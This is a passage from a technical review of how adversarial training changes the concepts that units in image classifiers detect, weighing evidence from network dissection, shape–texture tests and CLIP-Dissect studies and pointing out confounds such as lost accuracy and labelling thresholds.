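Chen and colleagues also counted the concepts that each unit matches, this time requiring an IoU of at least 0.01. Units in standard AlexNet matched 26.07 concepts on average, and units in robust AlexNet matched 22.43, or 14% fewer. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend.

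They interpret this as robust units responding to fewer kinds of input, and argue that an attacker therefore has fewer ways to make the network misbehave. But under the standard dissection settings, a robust unit counts as active on as many pixels as a standard one, so the count shows only that those pixels overlap with fewer of the listed concepts.

An IoU of 0.01 is also a very weak match. If a unit activates on 10,000 pixels in a dataset where lamps cover 8,000, it matches "lamp" when just 179 of its active pixels, or 1.8%, fall on lamps. At this threshold, a unit that responds to dogs could easily match the carpets and lawns that dogs lie on. A fall from 26 matched concepts to 22 therefore doesn't mean that a unit had 26 unrelated meanings and lost four of them.

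The average would fall if units became purer, for instance if a unit that responded to cats and cars began responding only to cats. It would also fall if units began responding to simpler things, because a unit that responds only to blue has far fewer related names to match than one that responds only to dogs, which can also match the names of a dog's parts.

The threshold is also harder to reach for colours. In the same example, the unit's 10,000 lit pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, so the dataset has 2 million pixels, and an average colour covers about 180,000 of them. For the unit to reach an IoU of 0.01 with that colour, about 1,880 of its lit pixels, or 19%, must fall on the colour. This is ten times the share needed for lamps. Replacing dog units with colour units could therefore lower the average even if both kinds were equally pure.

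A low count can even come from a unit that matches no concept. If a unit activated on a random 0.5% of pixels, its expected IoU with every concept would be below 0.005, so it would match none and look like the least polysemantic unit in the network.

Comparing units with the same label would remove some of these problems. Chen and colleagues did this informally for "striped". They took the unit with the highest IoU in each AlexNet layer and looked at the 49 training images that activated it most. In standard AlexNet, the images for the fourth-layer unit included curly patterns, and those for the fifth-layer unit included dog faces. The images for the robust units were more consistent, progressing from edges and vertical bars in the first two layers to grids and zebras in the last.

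This is the best evidence in the study that robust units are purer, but it comes from five units in each network, and the images that most activate a unit can look more consistent than the full range of images it responds to. Measuring purity directly would be a stronger test, especially if it compared units with the same label.

Purity and simplicity can also change together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that adversarially trained toy models represent fewer features because they drop those that small perturbations can disrupt. If ImageNet networks behave similarly, some robust units may have fewer meanings because the network represents fewer features.

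### What texture units do

Chen and colleagues found that networks with more texture units relied less on texture. They used a test from Robert Geirhos's group, in which each image combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A network that labels this image "cat" has used the shape, while one that labels it "elephant" has used the texture.

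Chen and colleagues used 1,200 such images in 16 categories. For each network, they left out the images it assigned to neither the shape category nor the texture category, which left 669 to 877 images per network. Standard networks chose the shape 22% to 26% of the time, and robust networks 65% to 70%. *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, 2023) studied the same shift in a wider range of architectures, including transformers, under both L2 and L∞ training.

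Other tests with altered photographs mostly gave similar results. Chen and colleagues took images that both versions of a network classified correctly, cut them into square patches and shuffled the patches, which destroys the overall shape but keeps much of the texture. Standard ResNet-50 still classified 58% of the shuffled images correctly, and robust ResNet-50 only 34%. When they reduced the images to silhouettes, the robust version classified 22% correctly and the standard version 4%. The one exception was GoogLeNet on images with altered textures, where the standard version scored slightly higher (13.7% against 12.5%).

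To see how individual units contribute, Chen and colleagues set the units' outputs to zero one at a time and ran the images with conflicting cues through the network again. A unit's shape score is the number of images that the network had classified by shape but labelled differently without that unit. Its texture score is the same count for images that the network had classified by texture.

The "spiralled" unit in the fourth layer of standard AlexNet has a shape score of 18 and a texture score of 22. Its strongest images include car wheels and clocks. Without this unit, the network no longer recognized some clocks and cars by shape, and some reddish-pink cars, birds and chairs by texture. The "banded" unit in robust AlexNet scores 17 for shape and 19 for texture, and helps the network recognize knives and bottles by both cues. The "cobwebbed" unit in standard AlexNet fits its texture label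 better, scoring 3 for shape and 17 for texture, and helps the network recognize animals by their fur.

On average, removing a texture unit from standard AlexNet changed almost twice as many texture decisions as shape decisions. In robust AlexNet, it changed about the same number of each. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust units are generalists that detect low-level features useful for both kinds of decision.

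The raw scores exaggerate this contrast because they depend on how many decisions of each kind a network makes. Standard AlexNet classifies about 2.8 images by texture for every one by shape. If removing a unit changed the same proportion of texture and shape decisions, its texture score would be 2.8 times its shape score. The actual ratio is less than 2, so a texture decision was somewhat less likely to change than a shape decision.

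Robust AlexNet has the opposite imbalance, with about 1.9 shape decisions for every texture decision. Equal scores therefore mean that each texture decision was nearly twice as likely to change as each shape decision. In both networks, decisions based on the less favoured cue were easier to disrupt, perhaps because the network was less confident about them. The difference in average scores may reflect each network's overall preference more than its texture units.

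The adjustment is further reason not to take the label "texture unit" literally, since texture units matter to shape decisions in both networks. A unit that responds to curves can help recognize wheels and clock faces as well as spirals. Stripes are rows of parallel edges, so a unit that responds to edges can help trace an outline as well as recognize a zebra's coat. Broden has labels for striped and spiralled textures but none for a single line or a curve, so such units are likely to be classed as texture units. Chen and colleagues recommend revising the categories and adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes.

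A network can therefore have more texture units and still rely more on shape. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes the general point that a dissection label doesn't reveal what a unit contributes to the network's decisions, which has to be tested by removing the unit. Removing one unit at a time can also mislead, because if several units have the same function, the others can compensate for the missing one, and all of them will seem unimportant.

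### The same shift without adversarial training

Chen and colleagues also dissected two ResNet-50s trained without adversarial perturbations. The first was trained only on stylized ImageNet, in which a style-transfer program repaints each photograph in a randomly chosen style. Repainting replaces the original textures but leaves the large shapes recognizable, so the network cannot rely on fur to identify a dog. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, it classified by shape 81% of the time, more often than robust ResNet-50.

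The first network, trained on stylized images, also had unit labels similar to those of robust ResNet-50, with more colour and texture units than the standard network and fewer object and part units. The second network had the same training followed by further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which largely reversed the pattern. Its classifications matched the texture 79.7% of the time, and it had fewer texture units and more object and part units than before the further training.

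Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for the shift in labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs lead a network to use texture and develop object detectors, while adversarial and stylized images lead it to use shape and develop simple, general-purpose features. Training on either adversarial or stylized images makes fine local texture a less reliable clue to the class. A standard network's dog units may depend heavily on fur, and might not develop when fur stops being useful.

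This explanation is plausible, but other networks show a similar pattern for different reasons. Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNets trained without class labels on self-supervised tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Bau and colleagues attributed this to weaker supervision, because the tasks did less to encourage units for named things.

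Another possibility is that many objects disappear from the labels whenever a network is worse at recognizing them in ordinary photographs, which make up most of Broden. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images is likely to do worse on these photographs, and further training on ImageNet would remove that disadvantage at the same time as it restored the object units. Chen and colleagues do not report how accurately either network classifies ordinary photographs, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of texture from that of accuracy.

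### The difference in accuracy

The same problem affects the main comparison. Robust ResNet-50 classifies 57.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version, and the other two architectures lose a similar or larger share of their accuracy. ImageNet has about 150 classes of four-legged animals, and a network has to detect fine differences to tell them apart. A network that does this poorly probably has fewer good dog units, whatever the cause of its poor performance.

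The shift was also larger in networks that lost more accuracy. In relative terms, ResNet-50 lost 24% of its accuracy, AlexNet 30% and GoogLeNet 38%. The net share of units that moved to colour or texture was 10%, 11% and 15% respectively. This pattern is what one would expect if accuracy affected the shift, but three networks are too few to establish a relationship, and a stronger effect of adversarial training might well increase both the accuracy loss and the shift.

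In some tests on altered photographs, Chen and colleagues accounted for the difference in accuracy between the standard and robust versions of a network by using only images that both had classified correctly. For ResNet-50, this left 27,343 of the 50,000 validation images. This filtering makes the test fairer, but it doesn't make the networks equally capable. It also didn't apply to the dissection, which used the Broden images.

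An accuracy-matched control would compare the robust ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 that reaches about 57.9% accuracy on clean images without adversarial training. One could produce this weaker network by stopping ordinary training early, using fewer training images or giving some of them wrong labels. If it also had fewer dog units and more sky units, lower accuracy would be enough to explain the shift. If it kept the standard network's mix of concepts, the shift would have to come from a more specific effect of adversarial training.

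No single control of this kind would be decisive. A network whose training is stopped early may have simple features because it hasn't had time to develop others, while one trained on wrong labels may have a different problem. Several controls that reach the same accuracy in different ways would be more convincing. Suitable networks may already exist. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) evaluated 48 ImageNet models trained using various techniques.

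The opposite control would be a network that resists attacks without losing accuracy on clean images. Chen and colleagues trained two candidate ResNet-50s with AdvProp, a method that mixes ordinary and adversarial images, using L2 budgets of 1 and 5. Both classified about 77% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the standard network. They chose the shape 32% and 37% of the time, compared with 22% for the standard network and 70% for the fully robust one.

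Some of the preference for shape can therefore arise without any loss of accuracy. It is unknown whether the same is true of the unit labels, because Chen and colleagues did not dissect the AdvProp networks. It would be wise to test the robustness of these networks with other attacks before dissecting them. The AdvProp networks scored 69% and 74% under PGD with a budget of 3, about twice the 36% of the network trained entirely on adversarial images. Such a large advantage could mean that this attack works badly against them.

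A recent experiment on a language model comes closer to the design missing here. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained one copy of GPT-2 Small further in two ways, with and without adversarial perturbations, on the same text in the same order. On a task that requires choosing the right one of two names to complete a sentence, 1,196 learned features were active in the robust version and 1,612 in the standard one. Both versions scored above 99% on the task, so the difference cannot be due to failure at it.

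On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, the robust version also used fewer features, 360 against 563. But it performed worse, scoring 0.44 against 0.67, and Elimadi declined to count this as independent evidence because fewer active features could simply reflect weaker ability. The same problem applies to the ImageNet comparison, where the network with fewer object units is also worse at recognizing objects.

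## Whether a unit keeps its label on adversarial images

Chen and colleagues dissected their networks with ordinary photographs, so the labels describe only how units respond to such images. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, asked whether such labels still hold on adversarial images. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) continued the work in a shorter paper with the same title. They asked, for example, whether a unit that responds to parrots in photographs still responds only to parrots under attack. They found that robust networks keep more of their labels than standard ones, although the training method they used directly rewards part of this result.

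### Bird units without birds

For the 2017 paper, Dong and colleagues made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Each version targeted a different one of the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probabilities for that photograph. The attack kept the L2 size of the change small while raising the target's score in three standard networks at once (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18). For every unit, they then collected the 1% of photographs and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most (500 and 5,000 images, respectively).

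The photographs that most strongly activated one VGG-16 unit showed bird heads. The adversarial images that most strongly activated it showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. Adversarial images of actual birds did not activate it strongly.

Units whose top photographs came from a few related classes generally showed this pattern. The classes of those photographs matched the target classes of the unit's top adversarial images, but not what those images visibly showed. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units respond to image patches that favour a particular output class, and do not truly detect objects.

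The targets came from the ten least likely classes for each image. A bird class is very unlikely to be among those ten for a photograph of a bird, so hardly any adversarial image both showed a bird and had a bird class as its target. This makes it especially clear whether a bird unit responds to the content of the image or to the target class.

### The consistency score

To compare whole networks, Dong and colleagues needed a number for how closely related a unit's preferred images are. For unit n and class i, let

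pᵢ = Pr(image contains class i | image activates unit n).

They measured how far apart two classes are using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. In their example, two kinds of domestic cat are 2 steps apart, and a Persian cat and a wolfhound are 4 steps apart. If d is the number of steps between classes i and j, their similarity is

aᵢⱼ = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The consistency score is the sum of pᵢ aᵢⱼ pⱼ over all pairs of classes. It equals the average similarity between two images drawn at random from those that activate the unit.

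A unit that responds to a single class scores 1. With σ = 1, the value used in 2017, a unit that responds equally to two classes 2 steps apart scores 0.57. It scores 0.50 if the classes are 4 steps apart or as unrelated as cats and lorries. The relationship between two classes therefore raises the score noticeably only if it is very close.

Real scores are much lower. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so even for a perfect detector of one class, only a tenth of the top 500 images can belong to that class. In 2017, Dong and colleagues gave as examples a bird unit that scored 0.17 and a yellow-object unit that scored 0.05. They also showed five volunteers 2,000 pairs of units and asked which unit in each pair consistently represented the higher-level concept. The volunteers agreed with the score on 84% to 89% of the pairs.

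The score does not measure monosemanticity. For example, the yellow unit may respond only to yellow, but it scores poorly because yellow things belong to many classes. The volunteers' question also combined consistency with level of concept, so their agreement does not distinguish between the two.

### Training that holds features steady

Dong and colleagues trained their robust networks to minimize a loss with three terms:

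α L(x, y) + (1 − α) L(x*, y) + β d(φ(x), φ(x*)).

The first two terms are the classification losses on an ordinary image x and its adversarial version x*. In the third, which they call the consistent loss, φ stands for the activations of a chosen layer and d for a distance. This term penalizes the network when an attack changes those activations. Ideally, it would use the perturbation that changes the activations most, but to save computation, they reused the perturbation that raises the classification loss.

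For the 2017 paper, the team fine-tuned existing networks against a ten-step targeted attack, weighting the two classification losses equally and setting β to 0.1. For the 2019 paper, they used single-step FGSM in training.

The table gives average consistency scores for the last convolutional layer in 2019. Arrows point from the standard network to the robust one, and the adversarial images were made with FGSM.

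| | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 → 0.0161 | 0.0116 → 0.0121 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 → 0.0287 | 0.0187 → 0.0220 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 → 0.0251 | 0.0133 → 0.0206 |

A unit would score 0.0261 if its images were spread evenly over about 38 unrelated classes, and 0.0133 if they were spread over about 75. An attack therefore reduces the consistency of standard ResNet-18 by roughly half and that of the robust version by about a fifth. The benefit of robust training is smaller in VGG-16 and close to zero in AlexNet.

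All three scores fall slightly on natural images, so they give no evidence that robust units respond to a narrower range of classes in such images. The units could still be purer in another sense, because replacing an impure object unit with a pure texture unit can lower such a score.

### Labels on natural and attacked images

Dong and colleagues also ran network dissection on the Broden images and on adversarial versions of them, made separately for each network. The attack takes several steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the percentage of units with a label in each category, again from standard to robust.

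| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural images** | | | |
| Colour | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Texture | 13.3 → 20.7 | 11.9 → 18.0 | 12.7 → 21.3 |
| Material | 0.8 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| Scene | 0.4 → 0.4 | 4.7 → 5.7 | 5.9 → 6.1 |
| Part | 6.6 → 4.3 | 10.2 → 8.6 | 4.3 → 6.8 |
| Object | 17.2 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 30.9 | 33.8 → 33.8 |
| Total | 38.7 → 42.2 | 62.4 → 64.6 | 57.5 → 69.8 |
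| **Adversarial images** | | | |
| Colour | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Texture | 12.1 → 18.8 | 2.9 → 14.1 | 4.3 → 15.0 |
| Material | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Scene | 0.0 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 1.4 | 0.6 → 1.2 |
| Part | 5.5 → 4.3 | 3.3 → 6.4 | 1.0 → 3.1 |
| Object | 10.2 → 11.3 | 6.4 → 17.4 | 6.1 → 6.8 |
| Total | 28.6 → 35.2 | 13.0 → 40.3 | 12.2 → 26.7 |

The robust version of every network has more labelled units on natural images. Texture accounts for 8.6 of ResNet-18's 12.3-point gain. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the gain in texture labels is larger than the total gain, because part and object labels decline. Texture labels were also the least reliable when human raters checked them.

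The percentages are consistent with layers of 256 units in AlexNet and 512 in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the sizes of their last convolutional layers. If these are the layers measured, AlexNet loses 2 of its 44 object units, VGG-16 loses 19 of 177, and ResNet-18 has 173 both before and after. ResNet-18's total could stay the same even if its detectors shifted from dogs to skies, as they did in the AlexNet of Chen and colleagues.

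Under attack, standard VGG-16 and ResNet-18 lose about four fifths of their labels. Robust VGG-16 loses just over a third, and the share of its units with object labels under attack is nearly three times that of the standard version. Robust ResNet-18 does much worse than robust VGG-16. It has more than twice as many labels under attack as standard ResNet-18, but most of the extra labels are for textures, and its share of units with object labels is only 0.7 percentage points higher, or about four units.

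Each total is the number of units that have any label on that set of images. A unit labelled "dog" on natural images and "sofa" on adversarial ones would count in both halves of the table. The share of units that keep the same label, which Dong and colleagues do not report, could therefore be lower than the totals suggest.

Any disturbance to the images should change some labels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the Broden images and dissected the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed 6% of the labels, and noise of 0.05 changed 18%, although the images looked the same. Adversarial images cause far larger losses in standard VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so those losses must depend on the direction of the perturbation,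 not just the presence of noise.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that deliberate perturbations change object and part labels more easily than texture and colour labels. A network with more texture units might therefore keep more labels because these labels are harder to change. As a rough estimate from the table, if each category had shrunk by the same proportion in robust ResNet-18 as in the standard version, about 16% of the robust network's units would have had a label under attack. The actual figure is 26.7%, so the different mix of labels explains only about a quarter of the improvement. In VGG-16 it explains almost none.

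### A second meaning or a false alarm

In the standard networks, a unit can look monosemantic on natural images and still respond strongly to images that contain nothing related to its label. Dong and colleagues call such a unit ambiguous, meaning it responds to various unrelated concepts. This resembles the definition of polysemanticity, but ambiguity and polysemanticity may have different causes.

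The polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, and people can see both in the images. The bird-head unit may be different, because an attack could make earlier layers produce the signals they normally produce for a beak or an eye. The unit would then respond when no bird head is present, but later layers would still use its activation only as a sign of a bird head.

Other experiments mostly support this account. Bau and colleagues attacked a photograph of a ski resort until a scene classifier misclassified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in parts of the image that contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important for recognizing the original class and the target class.

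In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on the Broden images and ranked the units of ResNet-152 by how much their active regions changed. In most of their comparisons, the units that changed most matched named concepts better than randomly chosen units did. When an attack changed the network's classification of an image from "table lamp" to "studio couch", a lamp unit responded less strongly and a sofa unit responded more strongly. The sofa unit's increase suggests that "sofa" is a fair description of what it passes to later layers, because there would otherwise be no obvious reason for an attack aimed at "studio couch" to activate it.

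A false alarm may be only part of the explanation. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied directions in activation space instead of units, using five standard ImageNet classifiers. They split the change that an attack causes in a layer into several directions, some of which were specific to the target class and similar across original classes and attack methods. An attack towards "banana" might push activations in the direction that real bananas produce, or in a different direction that ordinary photographs rarely produce. In the second case, a banana unit that responded to both directions would have a hidden second feature.

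Neither study by Dong and colleagues separates these possibilities. One could do so by tracing which units in earlier layers activate the bird-head unit, first on photographs of birds and then on attacked images without birds. If the same eye and beak units activated it in both cases, the response would be a false alarm. If different units did, the bird-head unit would be polysemantic in a way that cannot be seen from natural images alone.

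### How much the training method explains

The consistent loss penalizes changes in a layer's activations under attack. In 2017 Dong and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, the same layer where they compared the representations of real and adversarial images, so they were partly training for greater stability there. They did not train a network without this loss, so their results do not show what effect training on adversarial images alone would have had.

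Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) provide some of the missing evidence in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They trained a VGG-16 on small colour photographs, half of them clean and half perturbed by PGD, using a loss with no term for internal features. They then divided the change in each unit's activations under attack by the size of its activations on the clean image. With an L∞ budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, this ratio averaged 1.48 in the last convolutional layer of the standard network and 0.23 in that of the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training can therefore make units more stable even when the loss does not target them directly. But Zhang and colleagues measured activations, not labels, so we don't know how many labels their network would have kept.

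The training attack in the 2019 paper is also a weakness. Dong and colleagues tested the trained networks against FGSM with a budget of 1, which changes each pixel value by at most one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Accuracy under this attack rose from 4.4% to 17.5% in AlexNet and from 4.4% to 27.6% in ResNet-18. Every perturbation within this budget has an L2 length of at most about 1.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, so it also fits within the L2 budget of 3 that Chen and colleagues used. Their AlexNet reached 22.3% against PGD with that larger budget, so the 2019 AlexNet is clearly less robust.

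Training against a one-step attack can also produce misleading results. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can learn to weaken the attack instead of resisting it. The loss becomes so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high. One such network misclassified 26.6% of the one-step adversarial images made against it, but 36.3% of those made against a different network.

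This matters for the consistency scores because Dong and colleagues computed them on FGSM images made against each network, so some of the improvement in the robust networks could be due to weaker test images. The dissection results are less open to this objection because the attack on the Broden images took several steps. In those results, ResNet-18's object units hardly improve.

FGSM training can produce networks that resist multi-step attacks. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared training methods on small photographs. An FGSM-trained ResNet-18 scored 42.5% against 50-step PGD, and a PGD-trained one scored 46.3%. For each method, they kept the version that did best on separate validation images, which guards against the sudden collapse in robustness that one-step training can cause. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that this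 collapse is common when training from scratch and much rarer when fine-tuning an existing network. Accuracy under a multi-step attack would show whether Dong and colleagues' networks avoided the collapse, but they don't report it.

The 2017 evidence has a different problem. Dong and colleagues found that, after retraining, units followed the visible content of adversarial images more than the target class, but they tested the retrained networks on images made to fool the original ones. Retrained ResNet-18 classified 46.4% of those images correctly, compared with 20.7% under FGSM aimed at the retrained network itself with a budget of 1, and 3.6% with a budget of 5. Its units may have followed the visible content largely because many of the old perturbations no longer fooled the network.

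### Why more object units survive than after PGD training

On natural images, object units fell by 5% in the 2019 AlexNet, 11% in VGG-16 and not at all in ResNet-18. After PGD training, Chen and colleagues found falls of 28% in AlexNet and 20% in GoogLeNet. AlexNet appears in both studies, so architecture alone cannot explain the gap, but the studies differ in several other ways:

- **Strength of the attack.** One-step training with FGSM may put less pressure on a network to give up fragile features than seven-step PGD with a larger budget.
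- **Clean images.** The training loss of Dong and colleagues includes ordinary photographs, so features that help to classify them remain useful. Chen and colleagues trained only on adversarial images.
- **The consistent loss.** This term might preserve object units by making them stable, or remove those that it cannot make stable. Without a network trained without it, even the direction of its effect is unknown.
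- **Layers.** The 2019 percentages appear to describe one late layer, while the PGD results combine between 5 and 12 layers per network. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because the increases in colour and texture units after PGD training were often larger in later layers.
- **The cut-off for a label.** Many units in the 2019 table have no label, so there must have been a minimum IoU, which Chen and colleagues do not appear to have used. With a cut-off, a unit that matches "dog" only weakly may never have counted as an object unit, so it can become a texture unit without reducing the object count.

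The cut-off could also explain why the number of labelled units rises in the 2019 results, because the extra texture units can be units that previously had no label.

Lower accuracy explains the loss of object detectors less convincingly here than it did for the PGD-trained networks. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from 66.3% to 54.0%, yet its object share stayed the same. VGG-16's accuracy fell the least, from 68.2% to 62.6%, but it lost the largest share of its object units. This is weak evidence because there is only one network of each kind, but it suggests that a network can become considerably less accurate without losing object detectors.

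## Labels from image-and-text models

Network dissection needs images in which someone has marked every concept. CLIP-Dissect avoids the need for these labels by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to identify what each image shows. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng applied it to a robust network and a standard one. The robust network had more colour units and fewer object units, the same broad shift that Chen and colleagues had found on ImageNet.

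### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. Training increases the similarity between the vectors of an image and its caption, and reduces it for mismatched pairs. The inner product of an image's vector and a word's vector then measures how well the word fits the image.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units using a set of probe images and a list of words. It uses CLIP to score every image against every word, which gives a table with one row per image and one column per word. It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each unit's activation map over all positions, so that each unit has one number per image. Each unit's label is the word whose column best matches those numbers.

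The result depends heavily on how one measures the match. Plain cosine similarity works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. A better measure looks at B, the set of images that activate the unit most, and gives the word t the score

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t).

The first term is high if the word fits all the images in B. The second term lowers the score of words that fit images in general, and λ sets by how much. If a unit's top images all show zebras, "animal" fits them as well as "zebra" does, but "animal" also fits many other images, so its score drops more. The version that performed best, SoftWPMI, gives each image a probability of belonging to B instead of using a sharp cut-off.

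CLIP-Dissect works with unlabelled images and any set of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. To check the method, they labelled the output units of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, where the right answer is the name of the class. For the 267 classes whose names are in Broden, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name 58% of the time and network dissection 44%, using the same images and concepts. Hidden units have no known right answer, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions themselves. In a sample of 500, they found 65.5% to be a good match.

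### What the method loses without location

CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activation map first, so it cannot compare where the unit is active with where a concept appears, as IoU does. If a unit responds to the grass under cows, network dissection would show that the active pixels lie on grass, whereas CLIP-Dissect would show only that the unit is active on pictures that fit "grass", "cow" and "pasture". A strong response to a small object can also have the same average as a weak response to the whole scene. For example, an activation of 16 at one of 16 positions and 0 at the rest gives the same average as an activation of 1 at all of them.

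For colours, however, ignoring location is an advantage because CLIP-Dissect's scores don't have the low ceiling that IoU has. CLIP-Dissect can therefore help check whether the extra colour units in robust networks are a product of the IoU calculation.

Oikarinen and Weng note that CLIP-Dissect sometimes assigns a higher-level concept than the unit warrants. Yan and colleagues also found that it tends to give more abstract labels than network dissection does. This should make colour units harder to find.

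CLIP-Dissect also gives every unit its best-matching word, even when the match is poor. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) shows examples of spurious labels in a model of infant learning. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, therefore keeps only labels whose similarity score passes a threshold.

### Colour units in place of dog units

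Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, used CLIP-Dissect to track units during training. In one case study, they trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They trained one on ordinary images and the other against PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, with otherwise identical setups. They labeled units with SoftWPMI, using Broden's images and concept names, and counted only units above a similarity threshold. The unit counts in the table are for the last block of layers.

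| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 94.3% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy under PGD | close to 0% | 50.0% |
| Colour units | 2 | 30 |
| Dog units | 15 | 1 |
| Car units | 11 | 3 |
| Cat units | 10 | 3 |

The robust network also had fewer object, scene and part units overall. Khan and colleagues report the same pattern across several trained models, though they discuss only one pair in detail.

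The two networks' labels looked more alike early in training and began to diverge after epoch 5 of 40. By epoch 10, the standard network already had many units for its target classes. Khan and colleagues followed ordinary training on a different task, scene classification, and saw units for lines, patterns and textures appear before units for objects and scenes. The robust network thus keeps a mix of labels typical of an earlier stage of ordinary training.

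### Lost concepts or more general features

Khan and colleagues interpret the result to mean that adversarial training harms the network's ability to detect high-level concepts, which may be a major reason for its lower accuracy on clean images. They argue that objects, scenes and parts depend more on fine patterns, which L∞ perturbations easily disrupt, while colours are more resilient.

Their other interpretation is more favourable to the robust network. The robust network's features are less specific to the ten classes, which could explain why robust ImageNet networks have features that transfer better to new tasks, as Hadi Salman and colleagues found in 2020. On this view, the standard network's features may be overfitted to CIFAR-10.

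The two interpretations can both be true, but the first includes a causal claim that the counts don't establish. The robust network can recognize many dogs, cars and cats even though only seven of its units are labelled with those names. Its overall accuracy is 83.4%, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so even if the network classified the other seven classes perfectly, it would need to be right on about 45% of the dogs, cars and cats. It presumably recognizes them by combining units that have other labels or none.

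Another experiment in the same paper weakens the link between labelled units and accuracy. Khan and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a scene classifier for covering a wider range of concepts. In ResNet-50, the number of units that passed the threshold fell by a third, from 544 to 361, without a loss of accuracy (49.1% before and 49.3% after). In ResNet-18, the same term raised the number of units from 106 to 148 and accuracy from 47.5% to 48.3%.

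The evidence for more general features is also indirect. Khan and colleagues did not test how well their two CIFAR-10 networks transfer to other tasks, and a colour label does not show that a unit would be useful for those tasks.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Dog, car and cat are both CIFAR-10 classes and Broden concepts. The last block feeds almost directly into the output, so a unit there may be labelled "dog" because training has made it a near-copy of the network's dog output. The drop from 15 dog units to 1 could mean that the robust network combines evidence for "dog" only in the final layer. Counting units for Broden objects that are not CIFAR-10 classes would help distinguish this explanation from a general loss of object detectors.

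A unit can also get a colour label with very little learning. In a study of pruning, Khan and colleagues repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed the smallest weights and reset the rest to their random starting values. Some units in the last block became interpretable, often as colour detectors, even though training had affected only which weights were removed. Thirty colour units are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training builds elaborate new colour features. They may be units that ordinary training would have turned into something else.

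The results may also depend on the similarity threshold. Khan and colleagues varied it on a standard scene classifier and reached the same conclusions about early and late layers, until it became so strict that some layers had no labelled units. They did not report this check for the robust network. If robust units match all words less closely, a fixed threshold will exclude more of them. This could explain some of the missing object units, but it would not by itself explain the extra colour units.

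The experiment also uses a single architecture and very small images. With only ten classes, a patch of blue is a good clue to a ship or an aeroplane, so colour may be more useful here than with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But Chen and colleagues found the same direction of change on ImageNet in three architectures, using a different measure of the match. Both studies used Broden's images and concepts, so they share any bias in that collection.

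*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) compares networks without using concept names, by finding small image changes to which some networks are much more sensitive than others. Most layers of adversarially trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 were more sensitive to smooth changes in patches of colour or to shading around edges, while most layers of the standard versions were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise. These results are for whole layers, not individual units, but they make it less likely that the shift towards colour is just a product of labelling.

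As on ImageNet, the robust network's lower accuracy might explain the shift in labels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that more extensively trained networks have relatively more high-level concepts in their last layer. Khan and colleagues could have tested this explanation by comparing the finished robust network with the standard network as it was when it first reached 83% accuracy.

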